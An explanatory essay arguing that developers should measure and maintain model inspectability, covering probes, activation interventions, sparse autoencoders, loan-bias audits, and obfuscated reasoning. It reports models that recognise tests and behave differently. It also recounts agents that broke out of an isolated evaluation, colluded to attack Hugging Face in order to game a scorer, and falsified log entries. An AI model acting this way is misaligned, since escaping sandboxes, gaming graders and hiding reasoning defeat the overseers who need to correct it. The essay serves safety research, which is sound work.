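# Interpretability as a safety requirement: keeping AI models inspectable as they grow, and detecting obfuscated reasoning

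## What does it mean to inspect a model's internals?

Interpretability is the study of what AI models compute internally and how this produces their outputs. The field exists because developers don't write a modern model's rules by hand. They choose an architecture, training data and a training procedure, which adjusts the model's weights, billions of numbers, until the outputs are good enough. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers need only design this process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

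That becomes a problem when a developer or a regulator wants to base a safety claim on what drives a model's decisions, and not only on good behaviour in tests. A decision factor is something represented inside a model that causes its output, so changing the factor changes the output. Inspectability is how well an inspector with stated tools and access can find a model's decision factors. Whether developers can treat inspectability like other safety properties, measuring it and maintaining it through every training run, depends first on what there is to inspect.

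### From text to activations

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the two components of a layer in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. An attention module moves information between token positions, so that the numbers at the end of a loan application can pick up the income stated at its start. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Each component adds its result to a running total:

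new total = old total + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Gemma-3-12B, a mid-sized open model from Google, has 12 billion weights and 48 layers. At each layer and token position, its activation is a list of thousands of numbers, and nothing indicates what each number represents. Sharkey and colleagues recount that single neurons (single entries in these lists) turned out to respond to several kinds of things, though early researchers had hoped each would stand for one. Inspectors therefore mostly look for directions, which are patterns spread across many numbers.

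### What an inspector can look at

The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places to look: a model's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers), the messages AI systems send each other, and the model's activations. An inspector with a copy of the model can also examine the weights.

Actions are the easiest to record and often the least informative. A log may show that an agent deleted a file but not why. Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, calls action-only monitoring a floor, adequate when a harmful action is obviously incriminating, and rates the chain of thought as the most informative signal available today. *Monitoring Monitorability* supports this, reporting that a weak monitoring model does better when it can read the reasoning of the stronger agent it watches. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*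 (2025), a position paper with signatories from several leading laboratories, also recommends monitoring the chain of thought, but warns that this misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

White-box methods read or change a model's internal activations and weights as well as its inputs and outputs. Taylor considers these methods a promising backstop. Developers have begun to use the simplest ones in some products, but the more advanced ones are not yet mature enough for broad safety-critical use.

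### How a probe works

The simplest white-box tool is the probe, a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. An inspector collects activations from examples with known labels, say loan applications from members of group G and from everyone else, and fits a list of numbers w and a single number b so that

score = w·h + b

comes out high for one set and low for the other. Here h is the activation, and w·h means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. If the score is above a threshold, the probe flags the input.

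Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers, and a probe has w = (2, −1, 2), b = −4 and a threshold of 0. One application produces the activation h = (3, 1, 2). Then w·h = 6 − 1 + 4 = 9, so the score is 9 − 4 = 5, and the probe flags the applicant as a member of group G. Another application produces h = (1, 3, 1). Then w·h = 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, so the score is −3, and the probe does not flag the applicant.

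A flexible enough probe can fit patterns that have nothing to do with the property. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend training a second probe of the same design on random labels, as a control, and subtracting its accuracy from that of the real one. If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones, its accuracy is only weak evidence that the activations encode the property. They also advise keeping probes simple, because a complex probe may compute the property itself instead of finding it in the activations.

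### Reading is not causing

If the probe passes that control, the inspector knows that the activation contains the applicant's group, but not whether the group affects the loan. The invented model is small enough to show why a model can contain this information without using it.

Suppose two versions of the model produce the same activation, (3, 1, 2), and approve any loan whose approval score exceeds 3. In version A, the next layer computes the approval score with weights (1, 0, 1), which give 3 + 0 + 2 = 5. Version B uses weights (1, 2, 0), which give 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. Both versions approve the loan, and the probe flags group G with a score of 5 in both.

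Now remove the information that the probe reads. The standard recipe subtracts from h its component along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

Because w·h and w·w both equal 9, the recipe subtracts w once, which leaves h′ = (1, 2, 0). The probe's score drops to −4. Version A now has an approval score of 1 and denies the loan. Version B's score is still 1 + 4 = 5. Group membership was therefore a decision factor in version A but only present in version B, and no probe reading could have distinguished the two versions.

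Real networks carry information they don't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance from models trained on a synthetic task, even when the property was random noise with respect to that task. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes experiments in which removing a property that probes could easily read barely hurt the model's performance on its own task. Barez and colleagues accordingly hold that a probe can support the claim that a model encodes a property, but not the claim that the model uses it. They would use probes to generate hypotheses and for triage, but they consider it inappropriate to evaluate a model's safety based on probe results.

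An inspector therefore has to intervene on the model to confirm a decision factor. Removing the information tests whether the output depends on it. Replacing it, known as activation patching, tests whether the information is enough to shift the output. The inspector runs the model on an input that has the property, copies the relevant part of the activation into a run on an input that lacks it, and checks whether the output changes. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a clear example of an intervention. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and fitted a probe to detect whether a black tile was on the square e4. When they altered the activation so that the probe read "white" instead, the network's next moves suited a board with a white tile there.

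Interventions also have weaknesses. If removing information leaves the output unchanged, that does not prove the model never uses it, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. Removal can also delete other information, so a changed output does not prove the model was using the information targeted. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) notes that much of the earlier evidence on removal concerned whether a model could learn to use a property again after further training, whereas an auditor wants to know whether the existing model already uses it.

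### A loan decision in a real model

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) ran both parts of this procedure on Gemma-3-12B. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, with one name associated with White Americans and the other with Black Americans. They forced the model to answer with a single letter for approve or deny.

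The model's outputs looked fair. It approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 favouring the White-associated name and 10 the Black-associated one. But inside the model, the average difference between the two sets of activations grew from a length of almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

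To test whether that difference could change the model's decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of it to the model's activations for 32 approved applicants with White-associated names. In layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the average difference turned almost every approval into a denial. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction for denied applicants with Black-associated names turned far fewer denials into approvals. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, denials flipped more often than approvals. The test gave no reliable result for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B because, after the shift, the model put less than half its probability on the two permitted answers.

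The direction can clearly change Gemma's decisions. But the average difference is only about 1% of the size of the activations, so adding 40 times that difference is a much larger push than changing a name ever produces. When only the name changed, the decision changed in about one pair in seventy, with no net lean. A placebo using pairs of names from the same racial group flipped far fewer decisions, which suggests that the effect is about race rather than names in general. However, the placebo differences were much smaller before the method multiplied them by the same factor, so some of the contrast may come from the weaker push. It is fair to conclude that Gemma holds race in a form that can change its decisions but mostly does not on ordinary applications like these, and that an audit reporting an intervention needs to state its size.

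Deleting the race field from an application would not ensure that a model ignores race. In a lending task, *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found that the internal representation of race in a model from the French company Mistral also responded to the university an applicant had attended, such as Howard or Brigham Young. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses such representations to audit models for credit and university admissions. The audit leaves the explicit race and gender fields neutral, directly changes the model's internal representations of race and gender, and compares the result with the usual test of editing the prompt.

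### What full inspection would deliver

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for, but other tools allow a broader search. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. People can name some of these features. A circuit is a map of the components that together produce one behaviour and the connections between them. An activation reader is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. A broader search can still miss information. For example, Tripathy and Buckmann found no feature for race when they ran sparse autoencoders on Gemma's activations, either because the information is spread over many features or because the dictionaries, at about 16,000 entries, were too small.

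Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a system that takes the computational facts about an AI system and lists its beliefs, goals and probabilities as they change. His simplified log for a chess program lists, in order, the goal of winning the game, a judgement held with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. He would also like such logs to show which earlier states led to which later ones, and which mechanisms were responsible.

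Chalmers wants whole propositions because concepts alone leave out what matters most. An inspector who knows only that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active can't tell whether the system is representing an instruction to kill or a prohibition on killing. Likewise, a lending model that represents the fact that banks often refuse some group is very different from one that has the goal of refusing them. Chalmers concedes that a complete log is impossible, since anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, and he would settle for the states that are active or most significant. He expects the work to take decades. No existing tool comes close to producing such a log, and a probe could never reveal propositions nobody anticipated, because it needs separate training for each one.

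### Three kinds of obfuscation

A model's reasoning becomes obfuscated when it still drives the model's behaviour but no longer shows in the evidence an inspector reads. This can happen without anyone intending it. Obfuscation takes three forms, and each defeats a different inspection tool.

A model can reason in its activations without writing any of that reasoning down. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the experts it interviewed disagree about whether "latent reasoning" designs, which do all their reasoning in internal states, will replace today's text-based ones. If that happens, inspectors will lose one of their strongest sources of evidence and have to rely on activations.

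A model can also write out reasoning that did not cause its answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this that needs no access to internals. The test varies one attribute of an application and checks statistically whether decisions shift. An attribute that shifts decisions counts as an unverbalised bias if the chain of thought cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other despite the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases.

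The debt ratio was identical in both applications, so it cannot explain why the answers differed. Religion may still have influenced the written argument, which then influenced the answer. A test on inputs and outputs cannot distinguish this from religion affecting the answer directly. The test is reasonably good at finding the biases it looks for, and it caught 34 of 40 when Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in a model and told it to keep them out of its reasoning.

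The remaining form affects the activations themselves, which still contain the information but in a form the tools no longer read correctly. In the earlier example, the probe used w = (2, −1, 2), and the activation (3, 1, 2) was the sum of (1, 2, 0) and w, where adding w marked the applicant as a member of group G. If further training changes this mark to (2, 2, −1) and the later layers adjust along with it, the same applicant produces (3, 4, −1). The old probe computes 6 − 4 − 2 = 0, subtracts 4 and raises no flag, although the model still represents the applicant's group as clearly as before and can use it just as well. Such a change in encoding is called representational drift.

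There is less evidence for this last form than for the loan cases. Drawing on 25 interviews and a literature review, the UK AI Security Institute lists human-interpretable internal representations among the properties that today's systems happen to have but later ones may lack. It also warns that developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on, so some could be lost without anyone noticing.

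## Why would inspectability be a safety requirement?

Developers usually check a model by putting it in test situations and recording what it does, but these tests lose value when the model recognises them. Inspecting the model's internals provides evidence that can fail for different reasons, so having both kinds of evidence gives more assurance than having either alone. But the internal evidence depends on properties that nobody designed into the model and that further training can remove. Unless developers measure those properties again for each new model, a safety claim based on them can become false without anyone noticing.

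### When models recognise tests

The UK AI Security Institute reports that leading models are increasingly able to tell when someone is testing them and to adjust their behaviour. Taylor judges that this already threatens the validity of some alignment audits, which check a model for harmful goals or tendencies.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how much a behavioural result can mislead. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that the model never took the harmful action in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in over 80% of them that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then looked for directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion. Some were as simple as the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". When the researchers pushed the activations away from such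 directions, the model voiced less suspicion. With some directions it also took the harmful action in up to 8 or 9% of cases, though in most settings the rate was between 0 and 5%. Pushing along random directions had neither effect.

A result of zero in 100 normally supports a fairly strong claim. If the scenarios were a fair sample of real situations, a model with a true rate of 3% would pass all 100 less than 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). But the model may behave differently in a test than elsewhere, and running more scenarios would not have fixed that. Anthropic interprets the finding mildly, because even at its worst the altered model did no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%, and the researchers think that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Still, nothing in the behavioural test alone indicated that the rate depended on the model's suspicion, and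 finding this out required access to the weights.

### Why a second kind of evidence helps

A model that acts on a fact must represent it somewhere, even if it leaves the fact out of its written reasoning. Henry, who develops probes, bases his case for reading activations on this point. He adds that these representations are only sometimes readable, and that he has not yet shown that his own probes work against agents that know about them.

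How much a second method adds depends on whether it misses the same cases as the first:

share missed by both = share the tests miss × share of those that the probe also misses

Suppose 100 models each have a hidden flaw. Behavioural tests miss 20 of them, and a probe that reads the models' activations would miss 30 on its own. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the probe misses 30% of the 20, so 6 flawed models pass both checks. But the training that taught some models to pass the tests may also have changed their activations. The probe might then miss 15 of the 20 models that the tests missed and 15 of the other 80. Its overall miss rate is still 30%, but 15 flawed models now pass both checks.

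To judge how much assurance a probe adds, a developer therefore needs to know its accuracy on the cases that other checks miss, not just its overall accuracy. So Taylor recommends keeping the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, and choosing ones that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources developers do train against. A detector kept out of training is called a held-out detector.

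### Properties nobody designed

*Loss of Oversight*, which Taylor and four colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2026, is the fullest account of what this evidence depends on. They interviewed 25 experts from leading AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, and concluded that the conditions that make today's oversight possible are likely to weaken unless someone intervenes.

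These foundations include text as well as interpretable activations. Current models reason, store memories and exchange messages in words that people can read. Nothing in machine learning guarantees this, and a later design could store its memories as lists of numbers instead.

Taylor and colleagues identify more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade and rate the main ones for likelihood and severity. They call a problem "likely" if they see a 55–75% chance that it reaches the stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research. A problem of the highest severity would substantially compromise a source of evidence and leave no clear fallback. They treat each problem as uncertain and base their conclusion on the whole set.

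If ten independent pathways each had only a 20% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real pathways share causes, so the true figure would be lower. One failure might also weaken a single source of evidence while leaving the others intact. The number of pathways is therefore a good reason to expect some current method to get worse, but a much weaker reason to expect developers to lose the ability to inspect their models altogether.

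These ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, and the experts disagreed on important points, including how much weight to give tests that tempt a model to misbehave and whether a model trained to be honest would stay honest in real use. In Taylor's personal view, people can currently usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, and can usually find hidden goals that a model is itself aware of. Flaws the model is unaware of, such as a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger), are much harder to find.

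White-box methods are the natural fallback if written reasoning becomes less useful. Taylor and colleagues consider them promising but too immature to make up for losses elsewhere, so a developer who lets the written reasoning degrade can't assume that activations will provide the same information.

### How a safety claim lapses

In the loan example, the old probe stopped raising flags because the model's representation of the group had drifted. The probe would also have stopped raising flags if the model no longer represented the group. The developer could distinguish these cases only by testing the probe on applicants whose group was already known.

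Taylor wants developers to state which properties their safety claims rely on, measure them, and forecast whether they will last, so that safety arguments do not "silently expire". The properties to track include representational drift, how much a model can work out in one pass through its layers without writing anything, and how well it can evade monitors. Anthropic already does some of this. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on opaque reasoning and secret keeping, which Anthropic treats as capabilities relevant to the model's risk.

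This step of the argument depends least on trusting interpretability, because even someone who thinks probes work poorly can agree that a developer who relies on one should check that it still works.

### Amodei's essay and its target date

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known earlier statement of the case in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argues that developers who don't understand a model's mechanisms can't predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out. Behaviour is especially poor evidence about deception, since a deceptive model would behave well on purpose. He compares relying on behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may tell you something but is unreliable. He adds that opacity makes the danger hard to prove, because nobody can catch a model "red-handed" in a deceitful thought, and that it keeps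 models out of some uses, such as mortgage assessments where the law requires an explanation.

Amodei hopes for something like a medical scan, which developers would run on a model before and after treating a problem. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable version within five to ten years. Anthropic set an earlier goal, that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was in a hurry because he thought extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. He described one exercise as a sign of progress. One team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

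By late 2026 Anthropic was using these methods much more, but it had not shown that it had met the goal. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic wrote that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses alignment. The goal concerns the tools' recall (the share of bad cases a detector catches) across most kinds of problem, which greater use doesn't establish. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote, in a passage that Henry quotes, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning those of large models acting as agents in complex environments with long chains of thought.

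Despite the urgency, Amodei opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage because it was unclear what a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Amodei wrote that nobody had yet seen solid evidence of deception by models in truly real-world situations. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provided such evidence, which came from the models' written reasoning.

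OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents contacted each other anyway, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

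Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full chains of thought. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

METR concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the main motive for the attack was to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. Much of what they did makes little sense without that belief, which a record of their actions could not have revealed. The actions alone might look like an attempt to steal the test's answers.

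Investigators do not seem to have examined the model's activations. METR could not query the research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. OpenAI says its own review covered chains of thought, actions and final outputs across millions of runs. Henry searched METR's 91 pages and found no occurrence of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic", and he reports the same for OpenAI's 51 pages. OpenAI could have done such work without publishing it, but the public explanation of the incident appears to rest entirely on what the agents wrote and did.

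Investigators can sometimes recover activations after an incident by running the recorded text through the same weights, but only if the developer has kept the weights available and the records complete. In this case the research model was unavailable, and METR estimates that its records covered a bit over 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board. The episode could still have been hard to interpret with full access, because it involved the kind of long, complicated agent behaviour that the DeepMind team had found difficult.

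There was also some doubt about the records. METR estimates that agents falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed, all on a small scale, and it could not rule out tampering it had missed. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors finally see. Either way, investigators would have benefited from evidence that the agents had not written. Activations could provide it if the agents could not access the stored copies.

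Even when transcripts are readable, people may see only another model's summary of them. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators on purpose.

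### Would monitoring have stopped it?

OpenAI claims the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That monitoring was not running on these evaluations. OpenAI had mainly applied it to the use of its models for internal coding and has since extended it to training and evaluation.

The claim is plausible, because OpenAI found that the models' chains of thought were highly explicit about attempts to deceive the scorer. But OpenAI was judging its own system and already knew what to look for. It gives no false positive rate (the share of harmless cases a monitor wrongly flags), and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

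The missing false-alarm rate matters at this scale. Küsters objects in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that spotting bad behaviour in a single run is not the same as raising useful alarms across millions of them. If a monitor reads 20,000 harmless runs and wrongly flags 1% of them, staff receive 200 false alarms. OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false, so checking these alarms could take up to 100 hours.

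OpenAI also had earlier warnings that did not depend on reading a model's reasoning. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that responders traced it to the evaluation. On-call staff decided that the run did not need to stop. Better visibility would have helped little if staff had treated the warnings it produced the same way.

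The incident is therefore better evidence for monitoring written reasoning, and acting on what it shows, than for reading activations. It also shows that such monitoring depended heavily on the models continuing to reason openly in text.

### Is a model too complex to explain?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott reject much of the programme, specifically the attempt to explain a model from the bottom up, neuron by neuron and circuit by circuit. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would therefore have to compress the model by a factor of at least a billion. They argue that if this were possible, nobody would have needed such a large model.

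A summary can keep a model's main patterns, but Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that it loses the rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, which are often the dangerous ones. They also think interpretability research has a poor record. In one study of a 70-billion-parameter model, researchers spent months identifying the components behind a single task, and their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

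The compression argument is convincing against demands to explain a whole model, but weaker against inspectability, which concerns the factors behind particular decisions. An inspector can test whether race changes a loan decision without summarising everything the model knows about chemistry or French. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour methods that identify and alter patterns of activity across many neurons. These are also white-box methods, similar to the probes and interventions in the loan examples. Their point about rare cases still stands. A detector that works on typical inputs may fail on unusual ones, so developers need to test it on those too.

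### Can inspection rule out deception?

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. In the passage that Henry quotes, Nanda calls it "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy", which is useful if it provides some signal and does not fail in the same cases as the other layers.

The main difficulty is showing that a model contains nothing dangerous. If inspectors find a suspicious representation, they can intervene on it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. But if they find nothing, the model may be safe or their tools may be inadequate, and nobody has a complete account of a large model's workings to check against. A capable enough model might even learn to arrange its computations so that the available tools give misleading results.

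The value of a clean audit result depends on recall, the share of deceptive models that the audit catches. Suppose that 10% of models like the one being audited are deceptive and that the audit catches 60% of those, with no false alarms. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are deceptive and the audit misses 40, so about 4% of the 940 models that pass are deceptive. Passing lowers the risk from 10% to about 4%, which is useful but doesn't justify calling the model safe. With 95% recall, the remaining risk would be about 0.6%.

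Behavioural tests have the same problem, so this is no reason to drop inspection. But a clean scan is not sufficient on its own, and a developer who reports one should also report how often the scan catches known problems.

### Why not just watch what models do?

Another objection is that the effort would be better spent on monitoring and restricting models' actions. A developer can block a dangerous command or reverse its effects even if the model's reasoning is completely opaque. Experts interviewed by the UK AI Security Institute disagreed about whether such measures will be enough to prevent harm.

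The Hugging Face case supports the objection, because OpenAI found evidence for two safeguards that don't require access to activations. In preliminary experiments, it found that a second model reviewing actions before they ran would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

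But some harmful actions, unlike breaking into another company's servers, aren't obviously wrong even when someone notices them. For example, a research agent might submit slightly worse work than it could have done. Reviewers who see only the work would need to judge its quality, which gets harder as the tasks move beyond what they understand. Evidence about the agent's reasons could reveal a problem that the work itself doesn't show. So action monitoring should probably come first for conspicuous harms, with inspection covering those that look like ordinary work or honest mistakes.

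### The requirement that survives

When a safety claim relies on a way of inspecting a model, the developer should name the property that makes the inspection work and show, on known cases, that each new model still has it. If a new model has lost the property, the developer should withdraw the claim or find other evidence for it. This rule is narrow enough to withstand the objections. A broader rule, requiring developers to explain an entire model or prove from its internals that it is not deceptive, would ask for more than any current method can do.

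The Hugging Face incident suggests that developers should also keep the weights and records that investigators would need, and decide in advance what staff must do when a detector raises an alarm.

A developer could avoid this rule by never relying on inspection. That would be reasonable for a system whose harmful actions are easy to recognise and stop. But if a system can do harm through work that looks ordinary, the developer would have to present other evidence that it is safe, and behavioural tests alone are weak evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested.

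## Do methods that map a model's features and circuits keep pace with its size?

A developer who must show that inspection still works on each new model needs methods that keep working as models grow. Larger models represent more things and combine them in more ways, so the broadest methods are the hardest to scale. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to list what a model represents and circuit maps to trace how those representations lead to an answer.

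A method for mapping features and circuits could keep pace with model size in four respects. It could explain a steady share of the model's computation as models grow. The compute it needs could stay small relative to the compute used to train the model. People could still understand each explanation in a reasonable time. And it could remain useful for a safety task, such as detecting deception, even when a method that needs less compute is available. Improving in one respect can make another worse. A larger dictionary of features explains more but takes more compute to train, and a more complete circuit map takes longer to read.

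### How a sparse autoencoder works

Models appear to represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers, by giving the concepts overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a way to pull them apart. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a version from OpenAI that first encodes the activation and then decodes it:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

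x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation x and multiplies the result by a matrix W_enc, which gives one score for every feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, which is a column of W_dec, adds up the results and puts back the offset. The sum x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to reduce the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction:

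loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Other designs let the number of active features vary and add a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the scores, so a higher λ leaves fewer features active. In either case, nobody specifies the features in advance. People or language models name them afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each one most.

For the activation (3, 1, 2) from the invented loan model, with b = 0 and k = 2, the encoder might give a score of 3 to a feature with direction (1, 0, 0), 2 to one with direction (0, 0, 1), 1 to one with direction (0, 1, 0), and less to all others. Only the two highest-scoring features are kept, so the reconstruction is (3, 0, 2) and the squared error is 1.

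Researchers usually report this error as a fraction of variance unexplained:

unexplained share = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − mean activation‖²

If the mean activation is (1, 1, 1), the lower term for this one example is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, and the dictionary leaves 20% unexplained. The effect of that 20% depends on the rest of the model. Version A of the loan model used the weights (1, 0, 1), so it still computes a score of 5 from the reconstruction and approves the loan. Version B used (1, 2, 0), so its score falls from 5 to 3, which no longer exceeds the threshold, and it denies the loan. Researchers therefore also replace the real activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

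### Dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

Until 2024 most sparse autoencoders were trained on small models, and nobody knew whether the method would work on large ones. Gao and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens of text. The activations came from a single layer five-sixths of the way through the network. Only 7% of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in 10 million tokens.

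With the reconstruction substituted for the real activation, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power. Prediction improves slowly as developers add computing power, so such a model is still quite good, and the figure doesn't mean that the dictionary explained 10% of GPT-4. But the loss is large for replacing one layer. The usual measure compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activation to zero. It is less informative because zeroing the activation ruins the model, which makes almost any reconstruction look good by comparison. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on that measure.

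Gao and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on model size. They trained dictionaries on a series of models that shared GPT-4's design, keeping the number of active features constant. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. The best-fitting curves included some error that no increase in dictionary size would remove, perhaps because part of the activation is unstructured noise.

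Enlarging a dictionary takes a lot of compute. For GPT-4, the amount of text needed to finish training a dictionary rose with roughly the 0.65th power of its number of features. If compute is proportional to the number of features times the amount of text, a dictionary ten times larger takes about 10^1.65, or 45, times as much compute. Gao and colleagues expect the amount of text needed to eventually rise faster than this, because otherwise each feature would get almost no training data.

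In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized model at the time. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Much of the extra capacity was wasted, because the share of dead features rose from 2% in the smallest dictionary to 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million in use.

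Many of the features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in images as well as text, although Anthropic had trained the dictionary only on text. Another responded to insecure code. When the researchers set its activation to five times the observed maximum, Claude wrote a program with a memory error that it did not otherwise make.

Templeton and colleagues still thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing than training the model. They also saw that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries to get their own features. This is awkward for safety work, where an inspector may care most about concepts that seldom appear in ordinary text.

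### What the dictionaries leave out

The unexplained part would be less worrying if researchers knew that it was noise. They don't, and the reported share can itself mislead.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes models whose activations vary enormously along one direction and much less along all the others. A dictionary that captures the dominant direction gets credit for nearly all the variance, even if it captures little else. When the error along that direction is negligible, the correction is

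unexplained share outside the direction ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w)

where w is the dominant direction's share of the variance. Dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total and so left only 0.04%. Outside the dominant direction, however, they left 33%, which implies that this one direction held about 99.9% of the variance.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another problem. Dictionaries for Pythia-70m, a very small open model, explained about as much of the variance before the model was trained as after. The regularities came from the distribution of tokens in the text, so they were already present in the untrained model. Explaining much of the variance therefore doesn't prove that a dictionary has captured anything the model learned.

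Scores also vary between layers of the same model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the unexplained share on the test prompts ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22, so a good score at one layer is weak evidence of a good score at the next.

Two dictionaries for the same model can also contain different features. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that about 70% of features differed between dictionaries trained on the same model and data from different random starting points. In five models with very uneven activations, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that pairs of dictionaries shared 47–63% of their features overall but only 5–11% of the 50 most important to the model.

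This weakens any conclusion drawn from failing to find a feature, such as the one for race that Tripathy and Buckmann could not find in Gemma, though it does not discredit features that someone has found and confirmed by intervening on them.

### How an attribution graph traces an answer

A list of active features doesn't show which ones caused the model's answer. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer, Sacramento.

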